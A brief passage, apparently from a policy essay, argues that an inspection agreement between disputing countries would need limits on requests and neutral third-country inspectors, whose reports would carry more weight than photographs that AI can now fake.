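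An agreement would need to limit the number of requests, so that neither side could use them as cover for spying. It should also include inspectors from countries outside the dispute. Their reports to their own governments would be more convincing than photographs, which AI can now fake.
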